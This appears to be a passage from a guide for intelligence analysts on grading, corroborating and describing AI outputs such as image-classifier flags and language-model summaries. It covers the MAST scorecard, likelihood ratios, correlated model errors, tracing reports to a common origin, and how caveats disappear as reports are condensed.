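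The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) turns the nine tradecraft standards of Directive 203 into nine ratings. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) uses a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) for each rating. It gives illustrative scores for three existing tools, including ACT, which matches chat messages to vehicles and people in surveillance video, and WATCHMAN, which searches and links large collections of documents and images.

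| Item | What a system needs for a high rating | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describes the quality of its data and methods | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Shows how uncertain its data and results are | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | Separates its results from the underlying material and from assumptions | 1 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Presents other possible results | 0 | 3 |
| Customer relevance | Meets the user's needs and addresses implications | 2 | 3 |
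| Logical argumentation | Reasons clearly from the evidence | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency | Explains how results compare with earlier ones | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Gives clear, precise results with their likelihood | 3 | 2 |
| Visualization | Uses helpful graphics | 2 | 3 |

The separate ratings are more useful than a total. ACT's rating of 0 means that it offers only one match between a message and a vehicle, so an analyst must look for others herself. Blasch and colleagues considered this acceptable for a real-time tool, but it might make ACT unsuitable for a slower investigation.

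The accuracy rating is the weakest. Directive 203's standard is about whether judgments are accurate, but much of the scorecard's guidance is about expressing them clearly. ACT got its 3 because users can check the timing and likelihood visually, and WATCHMAN got its 2 for providing some narratives based on several kinds of intelligence. Neither explanation includes an error rate. Blasch and colleagues suggest that a new user could reasonably trust a tool with mostly certified ratings, but that goes too far if nobody has counted the tool's mistakes.

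### What happened when people used the scorecard

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether the scorecard predicts trust and performance. They built two versions of each of two systems, one expected to score well and the other badly. The better versions gave users more information about the system and its results. Users then rated each of the nine items from 1 to 4, for a total between 9 and 36.

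The first system, Facewise, judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The researchers gave it to 146 airport security officers, along with 80 pairs of photographs, half of them difficult. Its algorithm was right on more than 95 percent of the easy pairs but only about 60 percent of the difficult ones. The second, READIT, summarized and sorted documents. Twenty-three Homeland Security intelligence analysts had about an hour with it to work out the cause of a terrorist threat in an imaginary city, then wrote a short report. The documents included several plausible false leads.

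| Result | Facewise, high version | Facewise, low version | READIT, high version | READIT, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, on one standard questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 (report score) | 3.33 (report score) |

The scorecard totals rose clearly for both systems. Trust in Facewise rose significantly on the questionnaire in the table, but not on a second one. For READIT, only one component of the second questionnaire rose significantly. Performance did not differ statistically significantly for either system, and the READIT analysts with the better version wrote slightly worse reports on average. With only 11 and 12 analysts in the two groups, the READIT test could easily have missed a real benefit or harm. The Facewise test was much larger, and the officers with the better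 version took about two seconds longer per decision but were not clearly more accurate.

Officers also rated the better version of Facewise higher for accuracy, at 2.82 compared with 2.42, although Salehi and colleagues note that both versions made similar errors. An attractive display may therefore raise a rating that readers would take as evidence about the system's errors. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a later account of READIT's design, reports that users trusted the better version more and rated it higher on eight of the nine items. These results also measure users' opinions of the system.

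The ratings may also depend on who gives them. In an experiment on human analysis, 15 trained people scored 64 reports using criteria based on Directive 203. Individual scores were unreliable, but group averages had good reliability. An agency that adopts the scorecard should therefore have several people rate each system independently.

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, distinguishes three tests of analysis: whether it met tradecraft standards, was accurate, and made a difference to a decision-maker. None is perfect, and passing one does not guarantee passing the others. MAST mainly applies the first test to software. This helps in choosing and improving a tool, but a reader deciding whether to believe a particular flag needs the second test, accuracy.

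### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much an output should change someone's belief. For a flag, it is:

likelihood ratio = share of real cases that get a flag ÷ share of innocent cases that get a flag

A classifier that flags 90 percent of weapons sites and 2 percent of innocent ones has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45. A weapons site is 45 times as likely to get a flag as an innocent site is. To use the ratio, an analyst multiplies it by the odds before the flag:

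odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the sweep of 10,000 sites, the odds that a site was weapons-related started at 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies the odds by 45, which makes them 45 to 499, a probability of about 8 percent. On a list where half the sites are weapons-related, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 45 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. The ratio of 45 is the same for both lists, so it avoids the problem with the letter, which changed from one list to the other.

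The absence of a flag is also evidence, though the Admiralty Code has no grade for a source that reports nothing. The classifier leaves 10 percent of weapons sites and 98 percent of innocent sites unflagged, so the likelihood ratio for an unflagged site is 0.10 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.1. The odds that the site is a weapons site therefore fall to about a tenth of their previous value.

Ratios can also give meaning to a model's own score. Suppose that the tests sort the same classifier's outputs into three bands:

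| Score | Share of weapons sites | Share of innocent sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30% | 1.5% | 20 |
| Below 0.5 (no flag) | 10% | 98% | 0.1 |

A score of 0.91 should raise the odds of a weapons site 120-fold. In the nationwide sweep, that gives a probability of about 19 percent, not 91 percent.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that an output is worthless as evidence, however convincing it sounds. If an analyst asks a language model to argue that a state will close a strait, the model will probably do so whether or not a closure is coming, so its answer has a ratio close to 1.

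Samet proposed replacing the two-part grade with a single probability that a report is true, based on everything known about it. A single probability is simpler to read, but it mixes the new report with earlier evidence, so a reader who already knows that evidence may count it twice. A likelihood ratio covers only what the output adds, and readers who start with different opinions can use it.

The main drawback of the likelihood ratio is that somebody has to measure it. An untested classifier has an unknown ratio, which is not the same as a ratio of 1, just as a grade of F is not the same as an E. For broad questions about intentions, agencies seldom have enough past cases with known answers. Like the error rates behind it, the ratio applies only to cases similar to those in the test. Most policymakers will not multiply odds in their heads, so the analyst should do the arithmetic and give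 the chance before and after the flag.

### False precision

| Scheme | What a reader learns only from this scheme | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Admiralty Code | Whether the source has a record at all, and separately whether the claim fits other information | How many mistakes lie behind the letter |
| MAST | Whether the system shows its sources, assumptions and alternatives | Whether a particular output is right |
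| Likelihood ratio | How far this output should change the odds | How the system reached the output, and what the odds were before |

One objection to all three is that a grade makes a rough guess look like a measurement. The experiments with the Admiralty Code support this. If "fairly reliable" means 40 percent to one captain and 80 percent to another, a C looks more exact than it is. MAST totals have a similar problem, because they treat nine qualities as interchangeable. On the 0-to-3 scale, a system with a 0 for accuracy and a 3 for everything else would total 24, above ACT's 17.

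Likelihood ratios are the most likely to mislead, because "45" looks like the result of a careful experiment. The vendor's test produced no false alarms on 150 innocent sites, so dividing by the observed rate would give an infinite ratio. The least favorable rates from the earlier calculations, 56 percent sensitivity and 2 percent false alarms, give a ratio of 28, while the original 90 percent sensitivity with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent gives 900. An honest analyst would write "probably at least 28" and state how many sites the vendor tested.

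Leaving out the grade would not solve the problem, though. Calling Curveball "credible" did at least as much harm as a bad grade could have, and the word was harder to challenge because it had no fixed meaning. An F would have described him crudely, but it would have led readers to ask who had checked him.

Samet had a different worry, that F and 6 give analysts "an easy way out" of a difficult evaluation. An agency could rate every AI model F and never test any of them. The remedy is to attach a reason to the letter, such as "F: vendor refused testing" or "F: no test on covered vehicles." Either label is more informative than a C chosen because it seemed safely in the middle.

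## Judging whether other evidence or other models confirm the output

Under the Admiralty Code, information gets the best credibility grade, 1, only if a different source has also reported it. An agency can get a second report in seconds by running another model on the same photograph or cables. That report confirms the first only if the two outputs are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in the other more likely.

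Agreement alone is a poor test of independence, because two good sources will agree most of the time simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unconnected models that are each right 90 percent of the time, which will both be right in 81 percent of cases. The cases that matter for judging independence are the ones the models get wrong.

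In the extreme case, circular reporting, one piece of information returns by several routes and looks like confirmation. This happened before the Iraq war. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that American clandestine reporting "too often used different descriptions for the same source," so analysts thought they had more corroboration than they did. Two vendors who sell the same model under different names would mislead analysts in the same way.

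### How separate outputs come to share a cause

Two developers may train their classifiers on the same pictures. If most of their examples of enrichment plants come from the widely published photographs of Natanz, both classifiers may learn to associate high fences with enrichment, and both may flag the same fenced fertilizer plant.

Two products may also contain the same base model, which one company trained and others adapted, and buyers can't always tell. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Google model, text-unicorn, with Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer. On the roughly 3,000 questions that both models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

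Developers who use the same labeled examples inherit the same labeling mistakes. If two developers had trained classifiers on the same purchased collection, and it listed the trailers captured in Iraq as weapons plants, both classifiers might have learned that error. The labels may also come from a model, since human labeling is slow and expensive.

One model's output can become another's input. If a translation program misses the word "not" in an intercepted call, a second model's summary and a third model's assessment will probably repeat the error. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) studied this in a controlled setting. Models had to give the correct value of a record, such as a warehouse's dispatch status, using only three earlier models' reports, which they were warned might be wrong. The researchers picked the true value at random, so background knowledge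 didn't help. Following the majority was a reasonable strategy, but it could lock a whole group of models into a wrong answer. As a remedy, the researchers tested having software read the original record.

Finally, an agency's own archive can make one AI output look like two sources. Suppose a March report cites a classifier's flag on a factory. In June another analyst asks a language model what the agency knows about the factory, and the model finds the March report and returns "suspected weapons plant." If she cites that answer as a second source, she counts the classifier's flag twice.

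Shared documents usually improve answers, which makes the exceptions hard to spot. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered 169 radiology questions with and without looking up documents. Looking them up raised agreement on 106 questions, and the majority was right on 95 of those and wrong on 11.

### How often different models make the same mistake

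Several studies have measured shared errors among language models. Kim and colleagues used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used mathematics problems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models for the probability of events whose outcomes were already known. Of these tasks, Spiro's is the closest to intelligence analysis.

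| Study | Models | Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | 14,042 questions | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 | 12,032 questions, most with ten options | The same measure was 42% | 13% by chance |
| Kohli | 9, from 7 companies | 1,000 sentence pairs | Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time | 99.99% if errors were independent |
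| Chen | 67, from 21 providers | 330 problems | Every model was wrong on 5.2% | 2.3% predicted from how often pairs failed together |
| Spiro | 3, from 3 companies | 568 forecasts | Errors had an average correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters |

A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Kohli converts the average correlation between pairs of models, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

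independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. The best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel on all three sets of sentences that Kohli tried.

Spiro's three models also erred in the same direction, overestimating how often events would happen. An analyst who asked them whether a coastal state would close a strait might have received three matching answers that were all too high. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Chen's pool included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. However, Chen's 5.2 percent rests on only 17 problems, so the true figure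 could be much higher or lower.

Choosing a second model from a different developer gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8 percent for the same family and 8.9 percent for different families. With another method, that share was slightly higher for different families.

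Asking the same model again provides even weaker confirmation. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions a researcher picks and on how independent models would be expected to behave. For example, models may all get a question wrong because it is hard. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained only about 7 percent of the main panel's shortfall in accuracy, so the objection does not remove the problem there. All of these studies tested language models, and none gives a figure for two image classifiers applied to images of factories.

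*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among separately trained models can identify correct answers better than a model built to grade reasoning. It identifies low correlation between the consensus models' errors as the decisive condition, so an agency has to measure that correlation for its own models and task.

### What a second flag adds

In the sweep of 10,000 industrial sites, the first classifier flagged 18 real weapons sites and, in the pessimistic case, about 200 innocent ones. The odds that a flagged site is real are 18 to 200. The agency now runs a second classifier on those 218 sites and keeps the ones that both classifiers flag.

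| Second classifier | Real sites flagged twice | Innocent sites flagged twice | Chance that a site flagged twice is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good: flags 90% of real sites and 2% of innocent ones | 0.90 × 18 = 16.2 | 0.02 × 200 = 4 | 16.2 ÷ 20.2 = 80% |
| Overlapping: flags 95% of the real sites already caught and repeats 60% of the false alarms | 0.95 × 18 = 17.1 | 0.60 × 200 = 120 | 17.1 ÷ 137.1 = 12.5% |
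| A copy of the first | 18 | 200 | 18 ÷ 218 = 8% |

The independent classifier multiplies the odds by 45, its likelihood ratio. The overlapping one multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6.

The agency cannot tell which row applies from the vendors' separate test results, because the overlapping classifier could have the same 2 percent false-alarm rate as the independent one. It might raise 200 false alarms across the country, 120 that repeat the first classifier's and 80 of its own. The agency has to run both vendors' classifiers on the same innocent sites and count the false alarms they share. On 1,000 sites, the first classifier would raise about 20 false alarms. An independent second classifier would probably repeat none or one of them, and an overlapping one would repeat about 12, so even a modest test could tell them apart.

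If the agency knows only the correlation, a formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives the overlap. When both classifiers have the same false-alarm rate, it reduces to:

share of false alarms repeated = false-alarm rate + correlation × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, a correlation of 0.26 means that the second classifier repeats about 27 percent of the first one's false alarms. If it still flags 95 percent of the real sites, a second flag raises the probability that a site is real to about 24 percent. The 60 percent in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, near the top of the range that Kohli found between pairs of language models.

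Disagreement can be more useful than agreement. If the overlapping classifier does not flag a site, the probability that the site is real falls from 8 percent to about 1 percent, because the unflagged group contains about one real site and 80 innocent ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) similarly found that a language model's answer is more likely to be wrong when a second model, at least as capable as the first, disagrees with it.

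### What counts as independent evidence

To bring a flagged site to even odds of being a weapons site, an analyst needs evidence that is about 11 times as likely to appear at a weapons site as at a flagged innocent site. The best evidence comes from a kind of collection that fails for different reasons than the classifier does. A high fence can mislead many classifiers, but it doesn't affect an intercepted call in which the plant's manager orders detonators. A purchase order that the analyst can read herself is better still, because she doesn't need a model to interpret it. If a model found and translated the order, a linguist should check the original.

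A second photograph is weaker evidence than a radar image, which might show whether snow or paint misled the classifier. But a good decoy may look right on radar too. Different kinds of collection can also be wrong together if a government falsifies what each one picks up, for instance by sending false radio messages about its dummy launchers.

Independent evidence doesn't support an output if it fits other explanations equally well. An agent's report that trucks arrive at the factory at night doesn't depend on the classifier, but trucks also arrive at bakeries at night. Similarly, an operations officer thought that one of the supposed confirmations of Curveball showed only that Curveball had been to certain places.

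The analyst's own reading of the photograph is a less independent check than it seems. Once she has seen "probable weapons site," an ambiguous pipe on the roof may look like a special exhaust system. If she confirms 95 percent of the real sites and 60 percent of the false alarms, her reading is exactly as strong as evidence as the overlapping classifier's flag. A better method is to give a colleague the photograph among a dozen similar ones, without the flags, and have him write down what he sees before anyone tells him which site matters.

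A flag can also distort later collection. Kerr and colleagues warn that collectors who start with a fixed idea of what they are looking for will almost certainly bring back data that supports what analysts already assume. A flagged factory gets more satellite passes and prompts more questions to agents, so its file grows whether or not the factory makes weapons. Collectors should also ask what the factory would look like if it made no weapons, and look for signs of that.

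### Tracing two items to a common origin

Suppose that the classifier flags a factory in March, and in May a liaison service reports that the factory is a suspected weapons plant. To find out whether the May report confirms the flag, the analyst can work backward:

1. Write down the exact claim that both items are supposed to support. If the liaison report shows only that guards surround the factory, it doesn't confirm that the factory makes weapons.
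2. Follow each item back, one step at a time, to the first observation, such as a photograph, a call or a person. At every step, note the date, the office and any software version.
3. Compare the first observations. If both items lead to the same photograph, there is one observation, however many reports describe it. If both lead to people, ask the collectors whether they are the same person, because the descriptions may differ.
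4. Put the dates in order. The liaison report came second, so ask whether anyone had already sent that service the flag or a report that used it.
5. Ask the owners of any models involved which base model they used, where the training data came from and who labeled it.
6. Look for shared oddities, such as the same misspelled name or the same wrong coordinates. Two sources can easily be right for separate reasons, but they seldom make the same strange mistake by chance. For two models, run both on cases with known answers and compare the errors.
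7. Check what each model could read. Search its prompt and logs for the other item, remove anything that relied on it, and run the model again several times. If the claim disappears, the model probably took it from there. If the claim remains, the model may still have learned it in training.
8. Count the separate origins that are left, and work out the probability from those.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for step 6 when nobody has an answer key. In separate questions, the analyst gives two language models a statement and its opposite, such as "the shipment arrived before the inspection" and "the shipment did not arrive before the inspection." Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. The method gives only a minimum for shared mistakes, because it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false statement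 and reject the true one from two models that are right. At worst, 37 percent of the claims that two models agreed on were false, and the method could prove only 11 percent.

The analyst often can't finish tracing two items to their origins, because a vendor won't name its training data or a liaison service won't identify its source. She should then count the items as one source and not give the Admiralty Code rating of 1. Finding no connection is weak evidence of independence when she couldn't check the most likely places for one. If she needs a figure for two flags whose relation is unknown, she should give a range, from 8 percent if the second classifier is a copy of the first to 80 percent if it is independent.

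She should also record where her tracing stopped: "A second commercial classifier flagged the same site. Neither vendor would identify its training data, and no one has compared the two products' errors, so we do not treat the second flag as confirmation." If the vendors later cooperate, another analyst will know what to ask them.

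## Writing the description so that a reader can use it

An analyst who has tested, graded and traced an AI output may have pages of notes on it, but the reader needs only a few sentences. Suppose the classifier that scanned 10,000 industrial sites has flagged a fenced chemical plant with a score of 0.97, and the analyst is writing a short report on the plant. The sample texts below, including the company and product names, are invented.

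### A poor description of the flag

> An advanced AI system assesses with 97% confidence that the plant produces weapons.

The sentence is easy to read, but almost every phrase in it is misleading:

| Phrase | Problem |
|---|---|
| "An advanced" | Praise, with no information about errors |
| "AI system" | Could mean an image classifier, a language model or a risk score, which go wrong in different ways. It also gives no version number to trace in a recall |
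| "assesses" | Analysts use this verb for their own judgments. A classifier only attaches a label |
| "with 97% confidence" | This is the classifier's own score, but a reader may take it for a likelihood or for the analyst's confidence in her evidence. ODNI keeps those two in separate sentences, and here they share one number |
| "that the plant produces weapons" | The label was "probable weapons-related site," which could also fit a warehouse |

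The sentence also omits the vendor's test results, which are compatible with as few as 8 percent of the flags being right.

### A better description

> A commercial image classifier (PlantFinder 3.1, trained on pictures through 2024) flagged this site in a photograph of March 3, 2026, while scanning 10,000 sites. In the vendor's test, it found nine of ten weapons sites and wrongly flagged none of 150 others. That test is too small to show whether most of the classifier's flags are right. Nobody has tested the classifier on snow-covered sites, and the vendor will not name the sites used to train it. No independent evidence supports the flag.

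This source descriptor is under 80 words long. Its most important sentence gives the size of the test, because "none of 150" sounds like a perfect record and few readers will do the arithmetic. The analyst mentions snow because it covered the plant on March 3. If she also listed fog, darkness and fresh paint, the reader might overlook the condition that applies. She leaves out the 0.97 because it is untested.

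The endnote holds the details that a reader needs to find the output:

> 1. UNCLASSIFIED. Northgate Imaging, PlantFinder 3.1. Output 26-004417, "Probable weapons-related site." Photograph taken March 3, 2026; output produced March 4, 2026. Threshold 0.90; score 0.97 (the system's own figure, untested). Extracted information: UNCLASSIFIED. Source document: UNCLASSIFIED. Descriptor in main text.

The output number matters more than the product name because PlantFinder 3.1 produced many other flags. The analyst cites the photograph in a separate endnote for anything she can see in it herself, such as the fence.

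ODNI requires writers to explain in the main text why a source is relevant if readers could not tell from the source itself. This will apply to many AI outputs. Someone who opened output 26-004417, for example, would find only coordinates, a label and a number.

The source summary statement then covers all the evidence together:

> This report depends mainly on one flag from a commercial image classifier, which is the only evidence of weapons work at the plant. The government has not tested the classifier. A clear satellite photograph shows a fence, guard posts and storage tanks, which a fertilizer plant might also have. Company records list fertilizer production, which conflicts with the flag, but the owner wrote them. A second commercial classifier also flagged the plant. Neither vendor would identify its training data, so we count the two flags as one source. Two chemical engineers examined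 the photograph without knowing about the flags and could not tell what the plant makes.

This report has few sources, but the statement is still worth writing because a reader who saw five separate endnotes might assume that all five pointed to weapons.

### A summary of human-source reports

Now suppose that the forty cables about the coastal state are reports from agents, and a language model has summarized them. A poor description would be:

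> AI analysis of 40 reports confirms that the navy is preparing to close the strait.

Forty reports are not forty sources, a summary cannot confirm what it summarizes, and "preparing to close the strait" is a judgment about intentions. A better version describes the agents and mentions the model last:

> Three agents reported that the navy had recalled crews from leave (endnotes 2, 3 and 4). A dockyard clerk, who heard it from sailors, supplied 30 of the 40 reports. A retired officer with a good record supplied nine but has not visited the base since January. An embassy driver supplied one, and his case officer suspects that he exaggerates. A language model drafted this summary, and an analyst checked it against the cited reports.

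The analyst should get the number of agents from the collectors. She should also copy the caveats from the original reports, not from the model's summary. If the model changed "his case officer suspects that he exaggerates" to "a source of mixed reliability" and she pasted in the new wording, she would have changed the descriptor without giving the explanation that ODNI requires.

She cites three of the forty reports the model received. ODNI wants enough sourcing for readers to assess and find the evidence, "while avoiding exhaustive source listings." It also bars appended citations whose only purpose is to show how much research the analyst did. A sensible selection is each agent's best report on the point, plus any report that contradicts it. The full list belongs in the saved record of the model's input.

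### Main text, endnote or annex

The plant's descriptor goes in the main text, next to the judgment. That still leaves the question of how much technical detail to include.

CETaS studied this question with British officials in 2023 and 2024. It interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, then ran an exercise that gave 16 senior officials fictitious outputs from a machine-learning classifier during an imaginary election-security crisis. A minority asked for details such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model. Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

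CETaS therefore recommends layers: a report that anyone can understand, with technical information available on request. For the chemical plant, the layers could be:

- in the judgment itself, the fact that an unconfirmed AI flag is the only evidence of weapons work;
- beside the judgment, the descriptor;
- in the endnote, the version, dates, output number, threshold and score;
- in an annex, the design of the vendor's test and the questions that the vendor refused to answer.

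Participants generally thought that most final reports need only state that AI played a part, because the analyst has already taken the AI's limitations into account. That is reasonable for a transcript she has checked, but not for the plant, where the judgment depends on the flag. CETaS also heard that details about a tool can lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. This is a good reason to describe a model's errors and leave out how sophisticated it is.

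Another CETaS proposal is less suitable. Analysts would reduce a model's technical measurements to two, accuracy and historic consistency, and then combine those into a single "statistical confidence" rating. PlantFinder could get a high accuracy rating from its vendor's test, although neither measurement accounts for how rare weapons sites are. Readers could not tell from a low rating whether the model had failed its tests or had never been tested.

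### When the system is classified

Suppose instead that the classifier belongs to a secret government program. The analyst can leave its name, version and sensor out of the endnote, as Directive 206 allows, but she should try hardest to keep the test results, since the reader needs those most. The results may be secret too, because a government that knew the classifier failed in snow could move its equipment in winter. In that case she could write:

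> A government image classifier flagged this plant. The program office withholds the classifier's test results at this classification level. The author has read them and would not rely on the flag alone.

Readers still have to trust the author on this, but they learn who is withholding the results and which way the results point. If she has not seen the results either, she should say so instead. "A sensitive and reliable system" would be the worst choice, because it would repeat the mistake of "deemed credible" in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

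### How caveats disappear

Nobody has to act dishonestly for a caveat to get lost. Here is how the flag might change as people shorten the report:

| Stage | Wording | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | "A commercial classifier flagged the plant as a probable weapons-related site, but most of its flags may be wrong." | The details in the descriptor |
| Opening summary | "AI analysis of satellite imagery points to a probable weapons-related site." | The warning about errors |
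| Spoken briefing | "Imagery points to a probable weapons site." | The AI, so listeners assume that a person identified the site |
| Another model's weekly digest | "Satellite imagery identified a weapons site." | "Probable" |

The official rules also allow some sourcing information to be lost. Under Directive 206, agencies modify sourcing in less classified copies and remove it if necessary. Sometimes only an identifier remains. In a crisis, an agency can send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it up to 30 days later.

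According to The Cipher Brief, a polished graphic can also suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, but the extremely detailed rules for endnotes offer little guidance on visual media. A map should mark the plant with a different symbol from confirmed weapons sites and label it "unconfirmed AI flag."

Language models are another way to lose caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening, each of which could affect the plant's descriptor:

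- dropping a quantity, so that "found nine of ten weapons sites" becomes "finds weapons sites";
- changing the past tense to the present, so that one test result sounds like a permanent ability;
- turning a finding into a recommendation, such as "inspectors should visit the plant."

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. They were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in those by human experts. Claude models did best. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Broad conclusions appeared in 45 more of ChatGPT-4o's summaries than of the 100 original medical abstracts when it was given a simple request, and in 60 more when it was asked to avoid inaccuracies.

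Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true, and the models they tested are now old. But the tendency probably persists, since Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also overstated evidence in research reports.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three findings that favor model summaries: people often prefer them to human ones, AI judges rate them higher, and they contain fewer invented facts. A summary could have all three advantages and still drop every caveat. Readers may even prefer it that way, because it is shorter and clearer.

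The form of a caveat may affect whether it survives when a text is condensed. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing Japanese video transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges more than formal ones, though the effect varied with how the researchers supplied the text. An agent's "I think he said Thursday" may therefore be more likely to be lost than a case officer's formal note that the date is uncertain.

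Warning people about a model's distortions may not be enough. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers reviewed paragraphs that an AI had written to express their views. Some had to acknowledge pop-up warnings, including specific ones, for example that AI tends to make political opinions more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it to their own. An agency should therefore have someone compare an AI summary with its sources rather than rely on a warning banner.

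### Attaching the caveat to the judgment

The analyst can make a caveat harder to remove by building the sentence around it. Compare these two:

> The plant may produce weapons, according to a commercial classifier that the government has not tested.

> The only sign of weapons work at the plant is an unconfirmed AI flag.

An editor can end the first sentence at "weapons" and it will still be grammatical, but the second is incomplete without its ending. The second is also better when a language model searches old reports, because the model may retrieve a claim without the endnote that qualifies it. Someone could still distort the second sentence in a paraphrase, but they would have to rewrite it rather than just shorten it.

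For a spoken briefing, the analyst can give the briefer two sentences to read out: "A commercial AI program picked out this plant. We don't know whether most of its picks are right, and nothing else points to weapons." She should also supply an answer in case someone asks how sure the AI is, such as "The program gave this pick a high confidence score, but nobody has checked what that score means."

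Counts are usually easier than rates to follow when read aloud. Briefers should not assume that every official is comfortable with statistics. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson struggled with them as prime minister, CETaS notes.

### Whether readers notice and use descriptions

Officials in the CETaS exercise scrutinized AI outputs much more than they usually scrutinize other intelligence, and wanted evidence that did not depend on AI. They thought an output could justify an investigation but not, on its own, a high-stakes action. Their requests for independent evidence support ending the plant's descriptor with the lack of it. However, the officials knew that researchers were watching, and the exercise did not compare different descriptions of the same output. CETaS also expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar.

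*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 40 members of the public read news articles that AI had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure of AI use. Half then saw one-line disclosures, and half saw detailed ones that described the AI's role and stated that a person had reviewed the article. Readers could spend a token to see an article's source.

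| Disclosure | Articles whose source readers checked | Readers willing to subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 46% | 28% |

A source descriptor should encourage readers to check more. However, not all of these differences were statistically significant, and readers mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason to check. Trust scores fell only with the detailed disclosures, and significantly only for lifestyle articles. Even so, 22 of the 34 people in the final analysis preferred the detailed version. Of the 11 who preferred one line, eight suggested letting readers open more detail on demand, which is close to the layers that CETaS recommends.

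The other six participants did not notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, although they were instructed to read it. A busy official with no such instruction may be more likely to miss a disclosure.

A companion paper, *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), reports eye-tracking results that seem to come from the same participants, so it is not a separate confirmation. One-line disclosures made readers' eyes linger and move around more, while detailed ones did not. The researchers suggest that a brief label makes people wonder what the AI did but doesn't tell them. If so, "this report used AI" would be a poor substitute for a descriptor.

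A disclaimer's position alone may make little difference. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in ordinary type, at the end in bold, or with no disclaimer. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The averages for the three positions ranged from 3.23 to 3.40 and did not differ significantly. People who saw no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12, so the ratings evidently measured something besides the disclaimer. One participant found the AI more convincing because its disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. A vague "may be inaccurate" can have this effect because it takes no effort to add. A specific limit, such as "Nobody has tested it on snow-covered sites", is harder to mistake for modesty.

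AI labels often lower trust in content, whether or not the content is trustworthy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, found that a label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. An earlier experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe found that AI labels made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that people with favorable views of AI react less, so the same label may affect a skeptical official much more than an enthusiastic one.

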